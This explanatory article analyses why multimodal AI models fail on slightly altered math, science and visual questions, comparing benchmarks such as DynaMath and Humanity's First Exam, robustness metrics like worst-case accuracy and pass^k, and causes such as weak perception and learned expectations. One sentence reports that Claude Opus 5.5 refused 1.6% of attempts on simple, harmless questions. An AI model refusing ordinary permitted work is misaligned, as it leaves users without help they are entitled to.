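# Why multimodal AI models fail on slightly changed questions and images

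## The question and the background it needs

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes text and images, and sometimes audio or video, and answers in text. The leading models do very well on standard tests. But a model that answers a question correctly may get it wrong when someone changes a number, a phrase or a detail of the picture, and researchers disagree about why.

*DYNAMATH* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses programs to generate many versions of the same mathematics question. One simple example shows the graph of a shifted absolute-value function, f(x) = |x − a|, and asks whether the function is differentiable at x = 0, which roughly means whether the graph has a single definite slope there. The graph is a V with its corner at x = a. The slope is −1 to the left of the corner and +1 to the right, so the corner is the only point without a definite slope. The answer is therefore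 "no" if the corner is at x = 0 and "yes" otherwise.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading multimodal model, answered one version correctly on every repetition and gave a wrong answer to another with 90% consistency. Zou and colleagues also tested it on eight other versions in which the sharp corner was not at x = 0. GPT-4o got seven of them wrong by placing the corner at x = 0. It answered correctly when the corner was at that point.

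That last detail makes the case hard to interpret. Calculus textbooks commonly state that |x| has no derivative at zero, so a model that had memorized this fact would get the unshifted version right without using the picture. But a model that misjudged the corner's position could make the same mistakes.

GPT-4o is long out of date, but newer models still show the pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and it got all four versions right on four tries each in 92.4% of the groups. The weakest model scored 68.7% and 18.6% on the same two measures.

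### How a multimodal model is built

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, the projector, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence. If the encoder's numbers do not capture where the corner of the V lies, the language model cannot recover that location by reasoning.

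Some developers omit the separate encoder. The model in *More Than Seeing* (2026) has a single layer that feeds image patches straight into the language model, and it learns from text and images together from the start. This is called "native" multimodal training, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also uses "native" to describe Google's model. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), this approach may connect text and images more closely, but it needs far more image-text data and can make early training unstable.

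For the three-part design the same report lists four stages of training: developers train the encoder, connect it to a finished language model, tune the whole on instructions, and finally apply reinforcement learning. Much of the early work consists of prediction. In the connecting stage, as *V-GIFT* (2026) describes it, the model receives an image I and has to predict its caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the projector to minimise

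L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, I)

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the caption. The penalty is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

This formula does not require the probability to come from the image. After the words "the dog stands on its", the word "four" is a good guess even without the picture. In ordinary photographs, the guess matches the picture, so training does little to teach the model to distinguish them. This is probably one source of learned expectations, general associations (such as "dogs have four legs") that can override what an input shows.

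Multimodal models are trained on too much data for anyone to read through and check for test questions, though developers do filter it by machine. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) puts the main pretraining stage of one Chinese model at about 4 trillion tokens, including 0.95 trillion from images and 0.92 trillion from text. That stage started from a language model that had already been trained.

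This long phase of learning from general data is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behaviour, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card (a safety and testing report) that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond.

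That intermediate text is the reasoning chain. A model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the final answer depends on the chain as well as on the question and the image. For the V-shaped graph, a good chain would locate the corner, compare its position with 0, and conclude. A chain that begins by placing the corner at 0 can be perfectly logical from there on and still end in the wrong answer. Length does not necessarily help: *ReMAP* (2026) reports that as multimodal models reason for longer, their attention to the original image declines. (Attention here is the weight that the network gives to each earlier part of its input.)

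All of this training ends before anyone uses the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September 2026, describes training data that combines public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff in June. After training, the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, normally stay fixed, and asking a question does not change them. A detail that someone changed this morning can affect the answer only through the input, which is why people in the debate speak of a static training distribution.

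### Kinds of contextual shift

A contextual shift is a small change to a question or to the material around it. It helps to sort shifts by what changes and by whether the correct answer changes too. The examples below all start from the graph of |x − 2|, a blue V with its corner at x = 2. The question is "Is the function differentiable at x = 0?", the options are "yes" and "no", and the correct answer is "yes".

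| What changes | Edit that keeps the correct answer | Edit that changes the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Does the function have a derivative at x = 0?" | "Is the function increasing at x = 0?" (no, the slope there is −1) |
| Numbers | The question asks about x = 1 | The question asks about x = 2 (no) |
| Image | The V is red | The corner sits at x = 0 (no) |
| Answer options | "No" comes first in the list | The options are "yes, with slope 1", "no" and "neither" (neither) |
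| Irrelevant material | An extra sentence mentions another function with a corner at x = 0 | None: material that changes the answer is relevant |

The middle column lists edits that preserve the answer, and the right-hand column lists edits that change it. Comparing the two helps distinguish recall from reasoning because they lead to opposite predictions, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out for text problems. A model that recalls a stored answer should keep giving it after a small edit that changes the meaning, and it may get a paraphrase of the original question wrong. A model that works out the answer should adapt when the meaning changes and still answer correctly when only the phrasing changes.

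Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model* that passing a test on paraphrased questions does not rule out recall, because a model that has memorised a question may still recognise it after light rewording. Heavy rewording can change the question's meaning or make it ambiguous. Learned expectations are even harder to detect with paraphrases. If a model relies on the association between dogs and four legs, its answer will be the same however the question is phrased. Tests for recall and learned expectations therefore have to rely mainly on edits that change the correct answer.

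Even then, the form of the question matters. "Is it differentiable?" has only one wrong answer, so we can infer little about why GPT-4o gave it. In another, more informative example, Zou and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, graphs of sine-like waves and varied the period, the distance after which the wave repeats. Whether the true period was π or 4π, the model mostly answered 2π, the period of the standard sine function. Random misreadings of the axis would have produced several different wrong answers.

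Published tests sometimes mix edits that preserve the answer with edits that change it. Kelly and colleagues renamed things, reordered clauses and varied the layout or attributes of images, while keeping the skill tested and the difficulty the same. Their edits include both kinds, so the overall scores alone cannot show whether a model recalled a stored answer or worked out a new one.

### The competing explanations

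One explanation is that the models answer mainly from patterns in their fixed training data and use the input for little more than selecting a pattern. On this view, a model fails when an edit moves the question away from that pattern.

This can happen through recall of test items. Recall requires contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in the training data, and it usually goes with overfitting, where a model fits those examples so closely that it does worse on new ones of the same kind. Learned expectations can cause the same failure even if no test questions leaked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have answered the wave question as it did without having seen it before, if most sine curves in its training data had a period of 2π. A developer who deletes every test question from the training data therefore removes the problem of recall but not the problem of learned expectations.

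The rival explanation is that the models reason from the question and image they are given. The chain of reasoning takes the number from the question and the position of the corner from the picture, so the result changes when either one changes. On this explanation, failures are occasional errors in a procedure that basically works.

A model can both recall answers and reason, though the two are often presented as alternatives. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new word problems to match a well-known public set in style and difficulty. Phi-2, a small text-only model, scored 6% lower on the new problems, which is a sign of overfitting. It still solved more than half of them, and it could not have recalled those answers. The strongest models of the time showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues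 lean towards the view that a model with enough reasoning ability can solve new problems even if the old ones were in its training data.

A model can also mix the two processes within a single answer. It may recall and correctly apply the rule that a V-shaped graph has no slope at its corner, but fill in the corner's position from habit instead of reading it from the image. So it makes more sense to ask how much each process contributes, and on which inputs, than which one is real.

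Three other causes can produce the same drop in accuracy without settling anything about recall or reasoning.

Weak perception is the most serious of them. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to sort the wrong answers of their 18 models by cause. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and only 8% to answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. A second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. This is decent evidence that perception matters a great deal, but the 8% may be too low. This scheme would very likely count GPT-4o's misplaced corner as a perception error, even if GPT-4o put the corner at zero because absolute-value graphs usually have one there.

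Run-to-run variation is easier to deal with because one can repeat the question. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and small error rates add up over repeated tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors fell independently and evenly across all questions, it would get all sixteen answers right in only about 70% of groups (0.978 to the sixteenth power). The actual figure was 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. Chance plays a larger part for other models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this strict measure came from questions that a model sometimes answered correctly.

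Finally, the test may be flawed. An edit can make a question ambiguous or leave the answer key out of date. Kelly and colleagues threw out 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed a check with human solvers, after a further audit found ambiguity, wrong answer keys, grading problems or edits that altered the task. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) whose makers skipped this audit could make models look much more fragile than they are.

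It matters which explanation is right because people use benchmark scores to predict how a model will do on untested inputs. Liu and Zhang warn that scores on a fixed set of questions may overstate a model's ability to generalise. If the model recalls test items, its score overstates its ability on nearly all new inputs. If it relies on learned expectations, the score may be a fair guide to ordinary inputs but badly wrong about unusual ones, and a medical scan or a damaged machine part matters because it looks unusual. If the model has trouble with perception, accuracy should depend on how hard the picture is to make out, whether or not its content is surprising. If its answers vary randomly, the average score is still accurate, but it is a poor guide for anyone who needs the right answer every time. Faulty questions usually cause correct answers to be marked wrong, so the model may be better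 than its score.

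## Measuring sensitivity across versions of one question

The V-shaped graph and the sine waves both come from DynaMath, a benchmark with ten versions of every question. Zou and colleagues built it because ordinary tests use only one version of each question, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model would also have answered correctly with different numbers or a different picture. Later benchmarks adopted DynaMath's measures, which are easy to misread.

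### How DynaMath works

Zou and colleagues started with 501 seed questions on topics such as geometry, algebra, statistics and graph theory, mostly at high-school or undergraduate level. They took 227 from existing datasets and collected or wrote the other 274. Science and engineering students noted how they would solve each question, and the team turned each question into a Python program. Each time it runs, the program picks new values at random, draws a matching picture and calculates the correct answer. For the V-shaped graph, the program picks the shift a, draws |x − a| and records whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". In 31 of the programs, the picture stays fixed and only the text changes.

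The versions of each DynaMath seed question differ in only one of seven ways: their numbers, their shapes and positions, the type of function (a line instead of a parabola, say), colours, mathematical symbols, the layout of a network of points and lines, or real-life content such as a calendar or a hand of cards. Some of these edits, such as new numbers, usually change the correct answer, while others, such as new colours, usually don't.

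The team ran each program ten times to generate 5,010 questions, then tested 14 models on them. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so the models nearly always picked the most probable word.

To define the scores, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly, and 0 if it does not. With N = 501 questions and M = 10 versions,

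average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ cᵢⱼ

reasoning robustness = worst-case accuracy / average-case accuracy

The minimum is 1 only if all ten answers are right, so a single wrong answer gives the seed question a score of 0. Suppose a model solves all ten versions of one question and five of the ten versions of another. Its average-case accuracy is 75%, its worst-case accuracy is 50%, and the ratio is 0.67. The name "worst-case" is a little strong, because the ten versions are drawn at random, without a search for the hardest one.

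The fourth measure, repetition consistency, involves no change to the question. The researchers ask the same version K more times and count how often the new answer matches the first:

repetition consistency(i, j) = (1/K) Σₖ [answerₖ(i, j) = answer(i, j)]

The bracket is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ, whether or not either answer is correct.

### What the models of 2024 scored

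| Model | Average case | Worst case | Repetition consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | not given |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 98.9% |
| InternVL2-76B | 54.0% | 24.6% | 99.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | not given |

Models' worst-case scores ranged from 11% of their average score for LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, to just under 55% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap also varied by topic. Claude's score fell from 81.0% on average to 62.7% in the worst case in algebra, but it fell by two thirds, from 55.3% to 18.6%, in analytic geometry, which includes graphs of functions.

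Zou and colleagues did not test their claim that these variations pose no challenge to humans, though it is plausible for the V-shaped graph. The 20 students who provided the human baseline answered two versions of each seed question between them and averaged 77.3%. There is no human worst-case score to compare with the models' scores.

The researchers argue that chance alone cannot explain the low worst-case scores, because the models repeated their first answer 92% to 99% of the time. But repetition consistency describes a single question, while worst-case accuracy requires right answers to all ten versions. If each of GPT-4o's answers had an independent 5.9% chance of being wrong, it would get all ten versions right only 54% of the time (0.941 to the tenth power), which is about its actual ratio. GPT-4o's repetition consistency therefore does little to rule out chance. For Qwen2-VL-72B,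 the same calculation gives about 90%, against an actual ratio of 51%, so chance cannot account for most of that drop.

Their count of individual cases is better evidence. On 21.8% of the seed questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed another in the same way on every repetition. This happened on 18.4% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 28.3% for InternVL2-76B and 29.9% for Qwen2-VL-72B. However, a temperature of zero suppresses most random variation. At that setting, a model that gives the wrong answer a 55% probability and the right one 45% will look consistently wrong, though in normal use it would often be right.

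A model can be highly consistent and still inaccurate. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four commercial models on which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. Gemini, in its fast mode, was 96% consistent with itself but only 43% accurate. When it was wrong, it tended to answer that the symbol pointed right, and a fixed bias like this produces consistent answers.

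Zou and colleagues read through 169 failures of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed 33.1% to misreading the figure, 26.6% to faulty reasoning, 18.9% to calculation and 17.8% to invented details. The pattern in the sine-wave example, where the model gives the same answer whatever the picture shows, accounted for only 4.1% of the failures, or about seven questions. The calculation errors point to a problem with the test itself, because random values often make the arithmetic awkward, so two versions that need the same method can differ in difficulty.

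The team also tried a prompt that told the models to reason from the image and avoid memorised answers. GPT-4o's average rose from 63.7% to 65.6% and its worst case from 34.7% to 36.1%, so the ratio between them barely changed. GPT-4o still put the corner of the V at zero with this prompt.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Worst-case scores on DynaMath have risen since 2024, when the best model scored 35.3%. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a family of open models, includes a DynaMath column labelled "worst case" that lists GPT-5 at 60.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 56.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 39.7%.

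Three months later, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gave DynaMath scores of 85.4% for GPT-5 and 80.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, without specifying the metric. These are almost certainly average-case accuracies, since GPT-5 did not improve by 24 points in three months. If so, the ratio of worst-case to average-case accuracy was about 0.7 for both models. This is a rough estimate because the two reports used different test set-ups, which can affect scores. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.0% in the later report.

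Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 also gives one unlabelled DynaMath number per model: 86.8% for GPT-5.2, 86.3% for Qwen3.5, 85.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 79.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. All four are above the students' average. Developers who report only this number leave out how sensitive a model is to changes in a question, which DynaMath was designed to measure.

Some of the rise could come from training on DynaMath, since its programs are public. Changing the numbers keeps a model from simply recalling a stored answer, but a developer could still train it on thousands of outputs from the same program. Zou and colleagues had no budget to test this by training a model, so they put three versions of a question into the prompt as worked examples and tested on a fourth. This raised GPT-4o's average only from 64.5% to 65.3% and Qwen2-VL-72B's from 53.7% to 57.4%. These small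 gains are mildly reassuring, though a few examples in a prompt are a weak substitute for training.

Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-Rho*, applied the same two measures to new questions and more recent models. They wrote 606 programs covering mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and again drew ten versions from each. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Mathematics: average | Mathematics: worst case | Physics: average | Physics: worst case |
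|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 72.4% | 94.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 61.8% | 87.4% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% | 60.3% | 87.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82.1% | 49.2% | 86.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.4% | 33.7% | 78.8% | 43.1% |

The gap between average and worst-case scores has narrowed for the strongest model but has not closed. GPT-5.4's worst-case score in mathematics is 80% of its average, compared with just under 55% for GPT-4o on DynaMath, though the questions differ. Models with similar averages can also differ widely in the worst case. In the physics columns, the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Qwen models are within a point of each other, but their worst-case scores are up to 14 points apart.

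GPT-5.4 scored lowest in biology, at 72.2% and 47.8%. Biology has only 23 programs, so each one accounts for more than four points of the worst-case score.

Azmi and colleagues show one failure on a question where a straight line cuts a parabola at two points, and the model has to find where the parabola has the same slope as the line. The answer always lies midway between the two points. GPT-5.4 got the question right when the answer was −0.40 but wrong when it was 0.01. The scoring is harsh for the second version, because Azmi and colleagues only accept numbers within 1% of the correct value. An answer of 0 would fail, though it is hard to tell from 0.01 on the graph.

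### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

DynaMath's worst-case score rests on one answer per version. When a model misses a version, the score cannot show whether it would miss that version every time. Kelly and colleagues separate the two cases in Humanity's First Exam by asking each question n = 6 times and counting the number c of correct answers. They then imagine drawing k of the six attempts at random. The probability that at least one of the k is correct is called pass@k, and the probability that all of them are correct is called pass^k:

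pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With k = 1, both measures equal c/n, the ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k goes up and pass^k goes down.

A model with five correct attempts out of six has a pass@1 of 5/6, or 0.83. Its pass@4 is a perfect 1, because any four attempts must include a correct one. But its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 0.33, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts from six leave out the wrong one.

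Raising the observed success rate of 5/6 to the fourth power gives 0.48, which would be the correct pass^4 if 5/6 were known to be the model's true success rate. But six attempts give only an estimate of that rate, and raising an estimate to the fourth power gives results that are too high on average. The counting formula avoids this bias. Its result can be too low or too high for one question, but the errors cancel out over many questions.

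For a variant family, a group of closely related versions j, the measures combine as follows:

family pass@k = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − pass@k(j))

family pass^k = Πⱼ pass^k(j)

If a model answers three of a family's four prompts correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on five of six, its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.33 = 0.33. One failure in 24 attempts lowers the score by two thirds. Family pass@4 is 1, as it nearly always is, because it requires only one success in 16 draws.

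DynaMath's worst-case accuracy is equivalent to family pass^1 with ten versions, since the model gets one attempt at each version and must answer all ten correctly. Family pass^4 is stricter because it requires four correct attempts at each version, but the families in Humanity's First Exam have only four versions.

### How errors compound and where they concentrate

Strict scores fall quickly over repeated attempts, even when errors are rare. If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% per attempt would shrink to about 70% over 16 attempts. A model at 99% per attempt would fall to 85%, and one at 95% to 44%. Because independent errors alone can produce a large gap between average and strict scores, such a gap is not evidence that a model is especially weak on changed questions.

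The useful measure is the difference between the strict score and this baseline. A model with evenly spread errors would need 99.5% accuracy per attempt to match GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 of 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors concentrate on particular prompts. If its errors were independent across attempts, it would answer a prompt correctly on all four attempts 91.5% of the time, but its actual rate (pass^4) was 97.5%. Its rate of answering correctly at least once in four attempts (pass@4) was barely higher, at 97.9%, so it almost always solves a prompt on every attempt or on none. If the four prompts in a family were independent of each other, each with a pass^4 of 97.5%, the model would solve all four on every attempt in 90.4% of families, only two points below the observed 92.4%.

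So the errors cluster strongly on single prompts and only slightly on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about 12 of the 544 prompts, spread over about 10 of the 136 families. A model that lacked a skill would fail all four versions of a question that needs it, but GPT-6.2 Astra usually has the skill and fails on one particular version.

By the same comparison, GPT-4o's worst-case score of 34.7% in the older DynaMath results was about halfway between two extremes. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently, its average of 63.7% would have led to a worst-case score of about 1%. If it had solved each seed question in all versions or in none, its worst-case score would have equalled its average. GPT-5.4's mathematics score in *Sci-Rho* is somewhat nearer to the upper extreme, at 72.4%, compared with a baseline of 36% and an average of 90.3%.

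Failures concentrated on the same prompts rule out pure chance but few other explanations. A model will fail the same prompt every time if the picture is hard to make out, if a learned expectation overrides the picture, or if the answer key is wrong.

### Three quantities that people confuse

Reports of "fragile" models may refer to a drop in average accuracy, to a low worst case, or to a large share of answers that flip after an edit. These can come apart completely. Suppose two models each take the same 100 questions, first in the original form and then in an edited one:

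| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 80 | 80 |
| Right on the edited version | 78 | 78 |
| Went from right to wrong | 2 | 15 |
| Went from wrong to right | 0 | 13 |
| **Average drop** | 2 points | 2 points |
| **Worst case over both versions** | 78% | 65% |
| **Share that flipped** | 2% | 28% |

The drop is the losses minus the gains, and the share of flips is the losses plus the gains. The worst case is the original score minus the losses. Model B changes between right and wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, even though both models look robust if judged only by their averages.

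The drop is the most relevant of these measures for detecting recall. A model that had memorised published questions should do better on them than on new versions, so it should lose more correct answers than it gains when the questions change. Losses and gains that cancel out suggest another cause. DynaMath's main scores do not compare new versions with the published originals, because all ten versions are new draws. Its low worst-case scores are therefore compatible with recall but are not evidence for it.

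Flip rates also need a baseline, because a model's answers can change even when the question doesn't. Zou and colleagues reordered the answer options in DynaMath's multiple-choice questions and found that GPT-4o's answers stayed consistent 90.2% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B's 92.2%. On unchanged questions, GPT-4o was 94.1% consistent and Qwen2-VL-72B 98.9%. Reordering may therefore have added about four points of instability for GPT-4o and nearly seven for Qwen2-VL-72B, even though Qwen2-VL-72B was slightly more consistent after reordering. The comparison is approximate because the unchanged questions were not all multiple-choice.

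When an edit changes the correct answer, the model's answer should change too. A study that combines such edits with edits that preserve the correct answer therefore has to count changes in correctness, as in the table, rather than changes in the model's answer.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many versions of each question the tester uses. A model with a 90% chance of answering each version correctly gets all four out of four right 66% of the time, but ten out of ten 35% of the time. A model's worst-case score on DynaMath, which uses ten versions, is therefore not comparable with its score on Humanity's First Exam, which uses four.

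## What the models of 2026 get wrong

GPT-6.2 Astra makes few errors on Humanity's First Exam. They occur on particular prompts, and the model usually solves the other versions of the same question. The November 2026 results for all 18 models help narrow down the cause, but they depend heavily on how the exam's makers chose the questions.

### How the makers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models failing at simple tasks. They grouped such failures under 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following an arrow, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Further versions of each question had to pass the same filter, with two more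 models added.

At least one model had therefore already failed each prompt in the exam, so the error rates are almost certainly higher than they would be on a random sample of simple questions. The filter also distorts comparisons over time. GPT-5.5 gets all sixteen attempts right in 51.7% of the families, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the team chose the questions partly based on GPT-5.5's mistakes. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team finished collecting questions, so comparisons among them are fairer.

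For the human baseline, four people solved the original version of each question (the seed) with pen and paper, without calculators or web search. The team dropped every seed that fewer than three of them got right. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, people were right 90.8% of the time, and most needed only a minute or two. The twelve best models all scored higher on single attempts, but their scores cover all four versions of each question, not just the seeds. Nobody measured how people would do on the strict score, which requires getting all four versions right four times each. Someone who slipped independently 9.2% of the time would do so in only about 21% of question families, so the strict score is a harsh standard for people too.

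The exam has 79 families with images and 57 with text only. Kelly and colleagues published 28 families and keep the other 108 private. Because the questions were new, the models are very unlikely to have memorised them, so memorisation can't explain either the right answers or the wrong ones. This counts against the idea that models do well only on questions they have already seen. They may still have learned the general type of question, since developers read the same social media posts.

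### Scores on text and on images

These are some of the scores at each model's highest reasoning effort. "Whole family" is the share of families in which the model answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts at each (family pass^4).

| Model | Single attempt | Whole family | Whole family: mathematics and algorithms | Whole family: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
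| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |

The top five models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right and average 85.8% on whole families. Their whole-family scores have margins of error of about four to six points, so the order from second to fifth place is uncertain. Some failures are refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, and without refusals its whole-family score would be 67.4%.

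The models fail more often on question families that include images. The nine best models score 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. Across all models, the gap ranges from 8.0 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46.4 points for Claude Fable 5.1. The models are less accurate on image questions even on single attempts, and the strict score magnifies any such difference, so the gap doesn't show that changing an image lowers accuracy more than changing the text.

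Among all the seeds the team tried, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%), where they tended to slip while copying or counting letters. The models showed the opposite pattern, averaging 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. Seeds that all four people solved were no easier for the models than seeds that one person missed, so general difficulty does not explain why these questions are hard for models.

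### What kinds of mistakes they make

Kelly and colleagues' language-model judge classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Most of these were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). In 16% of the failed cases, the mistake involved something partly hidden, such as one key in a bunch. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element.

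Weak perception explains errors with hidden objects well, because how familiar a key is has little to do with whether another key covers it. Near misses are harder to interpret. A model that counts 11 cups instead of 12 has probably miscounted, but a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs is also off by one, and it may be relying on what it has learned about dogs. To tell a misperception from a learned expectation, we need to know which wrong answer the expectation would produce, and the published categories don't include that.

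The 8% of wrong answers that fit the familiar version of a question are the clearest support for the view that models answer from patterns in their training data. In some of these, the model gives the textbook answer to a well-known riddle whose key condition has been changed. The changed condition is given in plain text, so misreading an image can't explain the error.

Faulty reasoning is rare in the strong models. The judge found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text, and 111 of them came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Faulty answer keys also explain few of the errors, since the judge flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct.

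These shares cover failures on questions that models had failed before, and 58% of those questions contain an image. The shares would be different for a set with more altered riddles and fewer crowded pictures.

### Which versions they fail

The seeds and their variants are about equally hard. For each of the twelve best models, the share of prompts answered correctly on all four attempts differs by at most 4.5 points between seeds and variants. The seed is the most-failed version in about a quarter of the failing families, as expected by chance. This mainly shows that the way the team wrote the variants did not make them unusually hard. It is not good evidence against recall, as it would be if the seeds had been public for years, because seeds and variants are both new and were included only if they made models fail.

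Failures within a family are only weakly related. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model fails just one version and solves the other three on all six attempts. Their whole-family scores are only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would be if the four versions were unrelated. The other strong models therefore share the pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra's errors. This suggests that failures are occasional errors in a procedure that basically works, though a learned expectation could also cause a model to fail just one version if only that version contradicts the expectation.

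Different models tend to fail the same version of a question. In families where at least three models fail, the most-failed version accounts for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures fell on a random version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models fail the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together have 11 failures in 324 attempts. The question had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

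This makes it unlikely that the failures come from quirks in one company's training data. Something about the prompt must be hard for models in general. The prompt may depend on a detail that image encoders tend to lose, or it may conflict with a pattern that all the models learned from similar pictures and texts.

About half of the shortfall on the strict score comes from prompts that a model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, so it can evidently extract what it needs from the input at least sometimes. An expectation that competes with the picture might cause this variation if the two influence the answer about equally, whereas a fixed stored answer would not.

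### Perception without familiar content

A cleaner test of perception needs pictures with no familiar version for a model to fall back on. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built one, called ActiveVision, in *An Exam for Active Observers*. A program draws random curves, shapes and paths and records the correct answer, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene, such as tangled ropes on driftwood. The 17 tasks include counting closed loops, following a curve through coloured zones and finding the differences between two panels. A model can't have memorised the layout, and it can't work out the number of loops from general knowledge about ropes.

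In July 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 items (10.6%), Gemini 3.5 Flash 8.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.9% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%, all at their highest reasoning effort. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. When GPT-5.5 received the questions without the images, it got 2 items right, so the wording does not give the answers away. It also got 2 right with the images when its reasoning was switched off, so at that setting the images made no measurable difference.

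All the models undercount, and they miss a larger share as the true number rises. When tracing a path, they usually lose it within the first two steps. On two of the tasks that involve comparing panels, GPT-5.5 at medium effort or above answered "none" nearly every time, so it missed every real difference and never reported a false one.

That last pattern suggests that weak perception and learned expectations can combine to cause errors. When the model cannot interpret the picture clearly, it still has to answer, so it gives a default answer based on what it has learned to expect. This default would do no harm if the model could interpret the picture. Researchers who assign each error to a single cause will miss this interaction.

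ActiveVision's items are hard from the start, so its results show that perception can fail on its own, but not that perception is what fails when someone edits an easy question. Its scores also predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, so 10.6% is probably out of date as a measure of the best systems.

Perception remains a weak point in newer models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had all answered correctly. One of them is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts, and 27.5% of the counting questions. The same model gets 96.8% of single attempts right on Humanity's First Exam. Both sets consist of questions that people can answer and models tend to fail, so the difference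 shows how much a score depends on which questions are selected.

Models share failures on this question set too. In an earlier round of tests, eight models all failed the same 461 questions in each of three attempts. These made up 16% of the whole set but 61.8% of the counting questions.

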